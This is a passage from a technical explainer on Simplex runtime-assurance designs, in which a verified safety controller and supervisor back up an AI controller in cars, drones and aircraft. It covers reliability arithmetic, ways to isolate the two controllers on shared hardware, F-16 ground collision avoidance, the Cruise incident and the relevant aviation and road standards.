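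R = e^(−kCt/E).

R is the probability that the software works correctly for a time *t*, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and *k* is a constant. In units where kt = 1, this becomes

R = e^(−C/E).

Suppose the AI has complexity 1 and the total budget is 10:

| Use of the budget | Chance that each part works | Chance that the system works |
|---|---|---|
| One system with effort 10 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
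| Three equal versions with a majority vote, effort 3.33 each | 0.741 | 0.833 |
| Two equally complex systems, effort 5 each | 0.819 | 0.967 |
| AI with effort 9, safety controller of complexity 0.1 with effort 1 | 0.895 and 0.905 | 0.990 |

The vote succeeds if at least two of the three versions work, which happens with probability 3R² − 2R³. The last two designs fail only if both of their systems fail, so they work with probability 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂). By this calculation, moving a tenth of the budget from the AI to a simple safety controller makes failure almost ten times less likely.

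A later version of the University of Illinois slides covers long periods, using a component that fails after ten years on average. By the formula, a single component has a 22% chance of still working after 15 years. Three voting copies have only a 13% chance, even if each gets the full budget, because most copies have probably failed by then. A single component with a backup of complexity 0.1 has an 89% chance.

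### What the model assumes

The two-controller designs in the table have a perfect supervisor, which always identifies the working controller, while the three versions rely only on a vote. With a perfect supervisor, the three versions would reach 0.983, so most of the apparent advantage of Simplex over voting comes from the supervisor.

A real supervisor also takes effort to build. Suppose it has complexity 0.1 and gets one unit of effort, which leaves 8 for the AI. If a faulty supervisor only fails to notice the AI's mistakes, the system works with probability 0.979. But every command passes through the supervisor, so a faulty one can also stop an AI that is working properly. If any supervisor fault brings down the system, the probability falls to 0.895, slightly lower than if all the effort went into the AI.

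A sorting exercise in the slides *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) shows how a supervisor can be incomplete. A programmer knows a slow, simple sorting method well but has only a 50% chance of getting a fast one right. The programmer can run the fast program, check its output and use the slow one if the check fails. Checking only the order of the output is not enough, because the fast program may have lost or changed some items.

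The model also assumes that the two controllers fail independently. This assumption matters less when the safety controller is simple. The AI with effort 9 fails with a probability of 10.5%, and the pair still beats the single system unless the safety controller also fails in more than 90% of the cases where the AI fails. For two equally complex systems, that threshold is 52%, and they are more likely to share weaknesses.

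The slides justify the formula by its fit with the assumptions and give no data from real projects. The case against voting depends on the formula's exact form. If quadrupling the effort only halves the failure rate, and the single system still works with probability 0.905, then three voting versions work with probability 0.932, which is better than the single system. The AI with a simple safety controller still does best, at 0.997.

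The result also depends on how simple the safety controller can be. If the controller has to drive through a tunnel and has a complexity of 0.5, the original formula gives 0.959 for the same split of the budget, which is lower than the result for two equally complex systems.

For a safety controller of complexity 0.1, the best split under the formula gives it nearly half the budget, which raises the probability that the machine stays safe to 0.996. But the AI would then fail with a probability of about 18%, and the safety controller would take over more often. The model covers only whether the machine stays safe, so it leaves out the journeys these takeovers would disrupt. It is also unclear how to count effort for a neural network, where much of the money goes into data and computing time instead of finding bugs.

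### Reserved time on a shared processor

The cheapest arrangement runs both controllers as programs on one processor, as the original Simplex did. It needs no extra hardware and survives mistakes in the AI's program, but an operating system crash or a broken processor stops both controllers.

The safety controller needs reserved processor time even while the AI is driving and the safety controller's commands have no effect. The AI may be stuck in an endless loop when the safety controller has to act, and if the AI can use all the processor time, the safety controller can't run before the deadline.

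de Niz, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, therefore give each control program a fixed time budget. It consists of the longest time the unverified program should need and the longest time a simple safe action needs. Suppose the AI should need at most 60 milliseconds in every 100, and the safe action needs 5:

1. At the start of the cycle, the operating system lets the AI run and counts the processor time it uses.
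2. If the AI finishes within 60 milliseconds, the supervisor checks its command as usual.
3. If the AI is still running after 60 milliseconds, the operating system stops it.
4. The safe action runs in the remaining 5 milliseconds and sends its command before the deadline.

In most cycles the safe action doesn't need the last 5 milliseconds, so other programs can use them. But engineers can't promise that time to an essential program, because the safe action may need it in any cycle. If the AI finishes its calculation later, the system also has to either use or discard the result, which is based on old sensor data.

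Guaranteeing deadlines also requires some spare processor time. De Niz and colleagues use a classic result that programs will always finish on time if together they need less than 69% of the processor and those that run most often have priority. With more exact calculations, programs can often use more of the processor and still be guaranteed to finish on time.

In a test of the method, a small drone had to stay inside a virtual fence. The supervisor checked commands with a general-purpose logic solver whose running time could not be guaranteed. When the solver took too long, the reserved code made the drone hover, and the drone stayed inside the fence. The solver was part of the safety system, so a supervisor needs a time limit as much as the AI does.

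### How the AI can slow the safety controller down

On a chip with several cores, the safety controller can be late even when it has a core to itself, because the cores share memory. *DeepPicar* (2017) tested a neural driving controller on a Raspberry Pi 3, whose four cores share a 512-kilobyte cache, a fast memory for recently used data. A neural network can easily fill this cache and push out the safety controller's data. The safety controller then has to fetch that data from the slower main memory, where its requests may wait behind the network's.

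Vivekanandan, Garcia and colleagues' slides about the Kansas drone cite a slowdown of more than 21 times from this kind of contention. The chip's cache was already divided between the cores, so dividing the cache is not enough to prevent such slowdowns. If a safety calculation takes 2 milliseconds when run alone, a 21-fold slowdown would stretch it to 42 milliseconds, which is too long for a machine that needs a command every 10 milliseconds.

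Chen, Feng and colleagues showed the effect in flight in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018). Their quadcopter ran both controllers on a single Raspberry Pi 3, which has four cores. The safety controller ran directly on the operating system. The complex controller ran in a container, which shares the operating system but limits the resources a program can use. The container had one core.

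To imitate an attack, the researchers ran a program in the container that only read or wrote a large block of memory. The drone drifted and crashed soon afterwards, although the program could not use the other three cores. After the researchers limited how often the container's core could access memory in each short period, the drone wobbled briefly under the same attack and then recovered.

The container itself used almost no processing power. The four cores were idle about 98% of the time with or without it, compared with 82% when the computer ran a virtual machine, which has its own operating system. The tested virtual machine imitated a different processor in software, so it used more processing power than a virtual machine usually does. The memory limit also delays the AI by pausing it whenever it reaches the limit.

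### One chip divided by a hypervisor

A hypervisor is a small program that runs directly on the chip and divides it between several operating systems. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety in deep-learning-powered autonomous systems*, used one to separate the two controllers. It gives each side its own cores and memory, and also limits interference through the cache and memory traffic. They tested it on a rotary pendulum, a rod that a motor balances by swinging an arm, and on a rover that drove along a corridor:

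| | Pendulum | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Control cycle | 4 ms | 100 ms |
| Cores for the AI side | 3 | 2 |
| Cores for the safety side | 1 | 2 |
| Operating system on the safety side | Small real-time system | Linux with unneeded services removed |
| Measured delay | 0.29 to 3.98 ms to send the state to the network and receive its command | 0.01 ms or less for over 99% of messages sent to the AI side and back |
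| Test | A strong push | A box thrown in front of the rover, and a simulated attack that doubled the AI's speed |
| Outcome | The safety controller restored the balance and returned control | The rover began its safety stop within 100 ms, and finished the course despite the attack |

On the pendulum, the slowest command arrived only 0.024 milliseconds before the deadline. The measurements covered 10,000 cycles, or about 40 seconds of operation, so a longer test might include commands that miss the deadline. If a command is late, the supervisor switches to the safety controller, so late commands would reduce the AI's time in control without making the pendulum fall.

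The safety side had a quarter of the chip's main cores, though its main steps, including reading the sensors and testing the state, took at most 0.013 milliseconds in total, about 0.3% of the cycle. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026) finds that only separate cores and fixed time windows strictly isolate timing by design. These methods leave much of the processor unused. Even with separate cores, engineers have to add time for memory contention to their worst-case estimates.

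The rover's safety controller worked partly like a filter. Near a wall, it limited the AI's speed to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s. It stopped the rover only when a wall or obstacle was very close, and a person then had to confirm that the AI could continue. The safety side also ran Linux, which is much harder to verify than the pendulum's small operating system.

Both networks were tiny, with only 769 parameters in the pendulum's, so these tests don't show how the arrangement would perform with a driving network that needs a graphics processor or another accelerator. Nesti and colleagues leave accelerated networks and the extra power consumption to future work. Three of the researchers own shares in Accelerat, the company that develops the hypervisor.

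The rover paper describes the added engineering work but gives no figure for it. Each port on the rover's computer had to belong to one side, which complicated connecting the lidar, motors, camera and network. The software that passed messages between the sides took several attempts to get right.

If the AI's operating system crashes or an attacker takes it over, the safety controller can keep running. A fault in the chip, its power supply or the hypervisor can stop both the AI and the safety controller.

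### Separate computers

In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (2009), Bak, Chivukula and colleagues moved the safety controller and supervisor off the main processor and into dedicated hardware. Vivekanandan describes this hardware as an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. The design survives faults in the AI's program, the operating system and the main processor. The 2009 team deliberately caused software and operating system faults while the system balanced a pendulum, and applied the design to a pacemaker. In an industrial case, Bak used model checking, an automated search through a system's possible states, to help verify the supervisor before generating the description of its circuits.

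The Kansas drone, first presented in 2016, has two ordinary computers. The complex controller runs on an Nvidia Tegra with four cores at 2.3 gigahertz, and the safety controller and supervisor run on an Arduino with one core at 80 megahertz. The slower chip is also at less risk from cosmic rays, which can flip bits in a chip's memory, because the risk for the whole chip grows with the number and density of its components.

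In a test with real computers and a simulated aircraft, the researchers shut down the complex controller mid-flight, and the safety controller took over. The supervisor also restarts the faster computer after a failure. Vivekanandan rejects the usual alternative of three identical computers because of their size, weight, power and cost, especially for small drones.

A second computer adds new faults. The USB connection between the drone's two computers sometimes failed, for example because of vibration. Both computers also depended on the same basic sensors, such as satellite positioning, so a wrong reading could cause errors in both.

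A vehicle may already have two computers that can back each other up. In *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance in Inherently Redundant Fail-Operational Systems*, Dörr, Sandmann and colleagues connect each computer's sensors and actuators through a small switching unit. If one computer fails, the other suspends less important work, such as entertainment, and takes over the failed computer's essential functions. In their prototype, this took at most 5 milliseconds.

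Their design saves a processor, but the switching units must be very reliable, so the researchers propose building each one in triplicate. The design also handles only the complete failure of one computer at a time. Detecting a computer that keeps running but calculates a wrong steering angle would require a different check.

The main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Faults it can survive | Faults that can stop both controllers | Extra hardware |
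|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs on one processor | Errors in the AI's program, and overruns if the safety controller has reserved time | Operating system or processor | None, but less time for the AI |
| Container on one computer | The same, plus excessive use of memory by the AI if its access is limited | Operating system or chip | None, but fewer cores for the AI |
| Hypervisor on one chip | The same, plus a crash of the AI's operating system | Hypervisor, chip or power supply | None if the chip has spare cores |
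| Separate computers | The same, plus a failure of the AI's processor | Shared sensors or power supply | A second computer or chip, and a connection |

### Delay, power and sensors

At 20 m/s, each extra millisecond of delay adds about 3 centimetres to the gap the braking car needs. Sending a message through the hypervisor and back would add less than a millimetre. The 5-millisecond takeover in Dörr and colleagues' prototype would add 14 centimetres.

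How the supervisor handles a missing message can matter more than the hardware. The drone's supervisor runs 20 times a second and waits one more cycle if the complex controller sends nothing. This prevents a single late message from triggering a switch, but in the braking car the extra 50 milliseconds would add 1.4 metres to the gap.

None of these measurements gives a guaranteed delay for a large driving network that shares its chip with the safety controller. There is also no public comparison of how much power the different arrangements use for the same task. One would be useful for a small drone, where a second computer uses battery power and adds weight.

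Sensors can add to the cost too. In Nesti and colleagues' rover, the AI used camera and lidar data, while the safety side used only the lidar. A car designed to drive with cameras alone would need a lidar to use Bansal and colleagues' verified obstacle detector. The price of a lidar is easier to find than the cost of fitting, calibrating and maintaining it as part of a verified system.

The second system can also make the vehicle less useful. Perception Simplex, for example, braked for obstacles in the next lane and completed only one route in ten.

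### Upkeep after the AI or the vehicle changes

A manufacturer that retrains the AI can keep the safety controller's proof, but it has to test the complete vehicle again, as the results of Terrosi and colleagues showed.

A new network can also disrupt the system's timing. Even if it drives perfectly, a larger network may need more processor time and cause more memory traffic. Engineers then have to measure the delays again and may have to change the time budgets or memory limits.

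Changes to the vehicle can invalidate the safety proof. A heavier load or worse brakes can lengthen the stopping distance, so the old recoverable set may include states from which the car can no longer stop in time. Vivekanandan's safety limits also depended on the aircraft. For one glider, they included the range of each control surface and a critical angle of 30 degrees between the wing and the airflow, beyond which the glider would stall. The team fitted its electronics to four aircraft, and each type needs its own limits.

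Recomputing a recoverable set can take less than two hours, as it did for Jäger and colleagues' robot. Measuring the changed vehicle, updating its model and testing the result on the road probably take much longer, but no manufacturer appears to have published the staff time or cost of a typical update.

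## How far does the arrangement limit autonomy?

A Simplex architecture leaves the AI in control under two conditions. The safety controller must be able to recover from every state the machine could reach before the supervisor's next decision takes effect. The supervisor must also be able to confirm this in time, using its own sensors and model. If either condition fails, the safety controller takes over, even if the AI's command was good.

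Neither condition depends on how good the AI is. A better AI makes fewer bad proposals, so the supervisor intervenes less often, but the region in which the AI may act stays the same. That region hardly restricts a fighter aircraft at altitude, but it can greatly restrict a car in city traffic.

### Speed, distance, places and tasks

The distance at which the supervisor can reliably detect an obstacle limits the car's speed, as with the lidar detector. Similar reasoning gives the gap the car must keep from a vehicle ahead. If both are travelling at speed *v* and the vehicle ahead can brake at a rate of at most *c*, that vehicle will travel at least v²/(2c) metres before stopping. The supervisor can therefore subtract this distance from the gap it would require to a stationary obstacle.

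With c = 8 m/s² and the same brakes and delays as before, the required gaps are:

| Speed of both vehicles | Gap, if the supervisor can rely on the other vehicle's speed and braking limit | Gap, if it has to treat the other vehicle as stationary |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 8.1 m | 14.3 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 23.5 m | 48.5 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 46.5 m | 102.7 m |

On a busy motorway, other drivers would soon move into a 103-metre gap, and the supervisor would brake each time. An AI that can predict lane changes could slow down gently beforehand and avoid the intervention. But it could not keep a shorter gap, however accurate its predictions were.

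Engineers can shorten the gap by improving the other parts of the system. If the car's guaranteed braking rises from 5 to 7 m/s², the gap to a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s falls from 48.5 to 36.4 metres. Longer-range sensors, faster checks or additional safety controllers also give the AI more freedom. Each change needs its own verification.

Some places are off limits to a car whose safety controller can only brake. Suppose the car must never stop on the tracks at a railway crossing. At every moment there is a point on the road where the car would stop if it braked now. As the car drives on, this point moves forward continuously, because the car's speed can't jump. To get across, the car therefore has to pass through states in which this point lies on the tracks. In those states the safety controller would stop the car on the tracks, so a supervisor that enforced the requirement correctly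 would never let the car cross.

Stopping on a level crossing doesn't make a car safe, so the safety controller needs a second manoeuvre, such as driving on until the car has cleared the tracks, and the supervisor has to check that there is room on the far side. Overtaking on a two-lane road raises the same problem, because the car isn't safe if it stops in the oncoming lane.

A machine can also be safe while moving. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of an aircraft circling in clear air and a spacecraft on an orbit that keeps it away from another spacecraft without using fuel. The AI can have a lot of freedom when the machine is close to a safe state like these.

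### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The F-16's Auto GCAS, which rescued the unconscious student pilot over Arizona, has a very simple safety controller. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The supervisor predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began this manoeuvre, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the two intersect, the system takes over. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

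A rough calculation shows how little this restricts the pilot. Suppose the aircraft dives at 30 degrees at a constant 200 m/s, with its wings level. Gravity offsets about one of the five g, which leaves about 39 m/s² to curve the path upwards. The aircraft then follows a circular arc with a radius of 200²/39, or about 1,020 metres, and loses about 137 metres of height before it is level. In a 60-degree dive it would lose about 510 metres. The pilot can do anything above those heights, plus an allowance for the buffer and the time needed to roll.

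The developers also had to decide how early the system could act without annoying pilots. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. After each run they rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Hobbs and colleagues report that, under the resulting criterion, an activation does not count as a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft could still avoid the ground. In the 30-degree dive, the aircraft descends 150 metres in that time.

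The first three design requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. The system must not activate during landings or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the recovery manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller safety buffers for low flying or turn the system off. Part of the pilot's freedom therefore comes from leaving some phases of flight unprotected, so an AI pilot would need another safeguard for landing.

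The system has a good record. The programme's manager told Air Force Magazine that it saved two pilots within four months of its introduction in September 2014, the first during a steep strafing attack. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated, so one may be older. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. That figure seems to come from the design work, since Lyons and colleagues describe it as the share of past accidents the system was designed to prevent. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in 2026, according to *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance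 system* (U.S. Air Force, 2026).

Neither organisation reports how often the system activates needlessly in service. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. One pilot in an earlier study thought a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off.

### The same idea in a light aircraft

How much the arrangement restricts autonomy depends on the task, as a version for light aircraft shows. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, a study for the FAA, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a NASA ground collision system tuned for general aviation. It protected the aircraft in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated situations.

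The researchers then used recorded positions from more than 8,000 real flights to calculate when the system would have taken over. It would have done so needlessly on more than 30% of them, mostly near airports. For example, it would have interrupted practice emergency landings and touch-and-goes, in which a pilot lands and immediately takes off again. The recordings covered a little over 3,000 hours, so the system would have needlessly taken over on about one flight for every hour and a quarter of flying.

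The system was already supposed to stay inactive in zones around runways, but it sometimes activated there anyway. Light aircraft also spend much of their time close to the ground on purpose. Hook and colleagues concluded that the system protects very well but needs more tuning. Shrinking the buffers or enlarging the inactive zones would reduce the needless activations, but could also lower the 98.5%.

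### AI-flown fighters and a taxiing aircraft

Since December 2022, AI programs have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses as a test aircraft. In September 2023 they flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but did not have to during those dogfights. The Air Force has since begun piloted flights and autonomy tests with more F-16s that AI programs can fly (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

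A dogfight is harder to supervise than a dive towards the ground because the terrain is fixed and mapped, while the other aircraft can turn at any moment. If the supervisor assumes that the opponent will make the most dangerous turn possible, it has to intervene at a greater distance, which restricts the close manoeuvring that is the point of the exercise. The safety pilots can instead judge when to intervene, but this provides no proof of safety.

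A taxiing aircraft is an easier case, because it can usually stop. In 2020, engineers from Collins Aerospace, Boeing and other organisations demonstrated a taxiing system in which a neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the centreline. Monitors checked the system while it ran and could slow or stop the aircraft.

Slowing down can be enough, because it reduces how far the aircraft would drift while stopping. An aircraft that points 5 degrees away from the centreline and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop from 10 m/s and drifts 2.2 metres sideways. From 5 m/s it needs about 6 metres and drifts half a metre. When the aircraft's position is uncertain, the supervisor can therefore reduce the speed first and stop only if the uncertainty grows.

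The arrangement limits the network very little as long as its estimates are good. An intervention halts the aircraft, which delays it and perhaps others. But a halted aircraft is safe only if nothing is about to hit it, so stopping on an active runway would be dangerous.

### When the standard safe stop is wrong

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation later that month.

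An engineering review commissioned by Cruise found that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull out of traffic. No verified safety controller had taken over from an AI, so this was not a failure of a Simplex architecture. But pulling over is a common choice of safe stop, and in this case it was dangerous.

A Simplex design could make the same mistake. If its model has no variable for a person under the car, a proof that pulling over is safe may hold in the model but not on the street, and the safety controller would still pull over as designed.

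A rule that the car must stay where it is after any collision until a person has checked it would have been right in San Francisco, but it would be wrong on a railway crossing or next to a burning vehicle. Auto GCAS handles this problem with a list of situations in which its standard recovery must not start. The list is manageable for a fighter aircraft because there are only a few such situations, but nobody can be sure that a list for city streets is complete.

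### Several channels instead of one fallback

A car can also avoid unnecessary stops if it has other ways to continue driving. In *The Safety Shell*, Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) propose a design with two or more complete driving systems, or channels, each with its own perception and planning. Like the cross-channel analysis by Fu and colleagues, the design checks every channel's planned path against every channel's perception of the road. The car makes an emergency manoeuvre only as a last resort.

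The arbiter, the program that selects the channel, works with the time that remains before the emergency manoeuvre would have to begin:

1. If the current channel's path looks dangerous in any of the pictures, the arbiter calculates how many seconds remain.
2. Every other channel has a threshold, which is higher for channels the designers prefer. When the remaining time falls to a channel's threshold, and that channel's path is safe, the arbiter switches to it.
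3. If no channel offers a safe path and only 0.4 seconds remain, the emergency manoeuvre begins.

In one simulated run, the first channel estimated that a pedestrian was well away from the road, while the second detected that the pedestrian was about to cross. The arbiter calculated that 1.6 seconds remained. The second channel's threshold was 1.5 seconds, so the first channel kept control for another tenth of a second before the second took over and continued the journey. The wait gives a channel time to correct itself and prevents some needless switches.

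The thresholds also allow gentler braking. From 20 m/s, a car needs 25 metres to stop at 8 m/s² and 44 metres at 4.5 m/s². The car covers the extra 19 metres in about a second at 20 m/s, so a channel that should brake no harder than 4.5 m/s² must take over about a second before the last moment when braking at 8 m/s² would still stop the car in time.

Hanselaar and colleagues compared the design with several alternatives in simulation, at speeds from 8 to 25 m/s. They made chosen channels miss a pedestrian or a vehicle, or report a pedestrian who was not there. "Finished" means that the car reached its destination within a reasonable time:

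| Design | One channel misses an object: collided / finished | Two channels miss the same object: collided / finished | Second channel reports a non-existent pedestrian in the lane: finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driving system, no checks | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | not tested |
| Separate safety perception and a simple fallback | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% |
| The same, but planning only in space both channels find free | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% |
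| Three perception systems, one planner | 0% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 100% |

With a simple fallback, the car was safe when only the main channel failed, but it never finished. This result overstates the disadvantage of a Simplex design, because the simulated version did not return control after an intervention. Switching back would have let the car continue after a brief error. It would not have helped when the AI never detected a pedestrian walking ahead in the car's lane, because the supervisor would have had to intervene repeatedly.

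Mehmed and colleagues' method, which plans in shared free space, did as well as the two-channel Safety Shell in these three tests. But when the main planner itself produced a dangerous path, the free-space design had to stop, while the Safety Shell could use its second planner and finished every run.

The three-channel results look better than they are because Hanselaar and colleagues never disturbed the third channel in the tests where the first two missed an object, so one channel was always correct. The tests show that the arbiter can use a correct channel, but not how often a real car would have one. The researchers know of no method for measuring how different two channels are, and they warn against generalising from their scenarios to all driving.

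The design also lacks much of what makes Simplex attractive. Its channels are full driving systems that are as hard to verify as the AI, and its arbiter relies on risk estimates instead of a set of states from which recovery has been proved possible. Hanselaar and colleagues set the limit for unacceptable risk at 0.25 on their own scale, a value that approximates the experimenter's subjective sense of what was unreasonable.

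### Requirements a supervisor can't check

A supervisor needs an exact condition to test, but many safety requirements don't come in that form, a problem Zheng and colleagues call the specification bottleneck. The requirements are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, accident reports and what people take for granted. "Maintain a safe distance" has a precise meaning only once someone has specified the context and assumptions. For the car at 20 m/s, it meant 23.5 or 48.5 metres, depending on what could be assumed about the vehicle ahead.

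Even a precisely stated requirement may be impossible to check during operation. Zheng and colleagues point out that some properties depend on hidden states, future behaviour or information the machine doesn't have, and others take too long to evaluate.

A pedestrian's intention is both hidden and about the future. The supervisor can only replace it with something it can measure, for example by assuming that anyone near the road may step out at any moment. Suppose a person at the kerb would need τ seconds to reach the car's path. Once the car is closer than vτ metres, its front will pass before the person gets there. Until then, it must be able to stop in time. With a reaction time *t* and a braking rate *b*, this requires vt + v²/(2b) ≤ vτ, so the highest safe speed is

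v = 2b(τ − t).

If a car brakes at 5 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and pedestrians walk at 1.5 m/s, a pedestrian one metre from the car's path limits it to 3.7 m/s (13 km/h), and a pedestrian two metres away limits it to 37 km/h. Human drivers pass people on the pavement much faster than this because they can usually tell who is about to cross. An AI may be able to tell as well, but the supervisor can't allow a higher speed based on a judgement that nobody can verify.

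The manufacturer then has to choose when the supervisor intervenes. If the supervisor enforces the worst-case rule, the car has to drive very slowly past every busy pavement. If it reacts only once a person has started to cross, the AI can drive normally, but the safety guarantee no longer covers pedestrians who step out suddenly.

Simplex leaves most decisions about courtesy to the AI, because a discourteous car isn't necessarily near a collision. A car that never lets anyone merge, for example, may satisfy every distance limit. The supervisor could enforce a few measurable rules, such as not stopping on a junction, but it doesn't restrict the rest of this behaviour or guarantee that it will be courteous.

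Choosing a landing site for a drone combines both problems. A conventional program can check that the ground is level, large enough and free of obstacles above a certain height. It would have much more trouble telling firm grass from a weed-covered pond, or recognising that children are about to run onto an empty playground. The supervisor could allow only sites that people have approved in advance, which is safe but prevents the drone from landing anywhere new in an emergency.

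### What this means for foundation models

This gap matters more with foundation models, the large general-purpose models that Zheng and colleagues consider. Such a model can follow an instruction like "wait near the entrance, but don't get in anyone's way". A supervisor can stop the vehicle from hitting people while it waits, but it can't check whether the vehicle is in their way. Much of the ability that a foundation model adds is therefore outside the supervisor's guarantees.

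Foundation models may help people write better requirements. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model could turn regulations and engineering documents into candidate rules, which independent tools and people would then check. The tools can find contradictions and errors of form, but a consistent rule may still leave out an important exception. For example, "after a collision, leave the traffic lane" is easy to express as a formula, and a checking tool would find no error in it.

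Zheng and colleagues also want learned perception to produce an explicit list of objects and their relationships, with the uncertainty about each, that a monitor can check. This helps only if the list is right, because a monitor that relies on the AI's perception can't detect what the AI has missed.

The supervisor could also correct the AI's actions or switch to the safety controller when uncertainty rises. Engineers would choose the thresholds from tests. Zheng and colleagues stress that these thresholds are evidence about how the system behaves, not formal guarantees.

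One proposal is to verify small, checkable parts first and extend the verified region step by step. That seems reasonable, but it means the guaranteed part of the vehicle's behaviour will grow more slowly than the model's abilities.

### What aviation and road standards allow

Aviation has a standard for this kind of design, ASTM F3269, which ASTM International published in 2017. It describes how to keep an aircraft safe when some of its functions are too complex to assure by the usual methods, and it places the strict requirements on the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions. The first edition covered uncrewed aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. The taxiing demonstration followed this standard, and Hook and colleagues use its architecture to describe their ground collision system. Following the standard is voluntary, and an aviation authority still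 has to accept the result for a particular aircraft.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024. Under this guidance, if an applicant can't fully explain a network or assure how it learned, a monitor with a conventional backup may cover the remaining risk. The agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation in November 2025.

In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles, such as introducing AI in small steps, but no criteria for approving a supervised network. The FAA paid for the study by Hook and colleagues, but the study carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

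For cars, a supervisor can reduce the evidence required of the AI under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems. The standard grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and lets engineers divide a requirement between two sufficiently independent parts. The supervisor and its safety controller can carry the full D requirement, while the AI needs only ordinary quality management for that requirement.

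But ISO 26262 deals with faults, while ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, such as an AI's failure to detect an unusual pedestrian. Hanselaar and colleagues describe ISO 21448 as concentrating on finding and removing these insufficiencies during development, through repeated testing and redesign. A manufacturer that relies on a supervisor therefore still has to look for the situations its AI handles badly. In December 2024, ISO/PAS 8800 added guidance specific to AI in road vehicles.

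Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as a near-term route to certifying controllers that don't fit traditional standards. But a supervisor can reasonably reduce the evidence required about the AI only for the dangers the supervisor guards against. If a car's supervisor prevents collisions with large stationary obstacles, the manufacturer needs less evidence that the AI avoids them, but still needs as much evidence as before that it yields to cyclists and stops at red lights.
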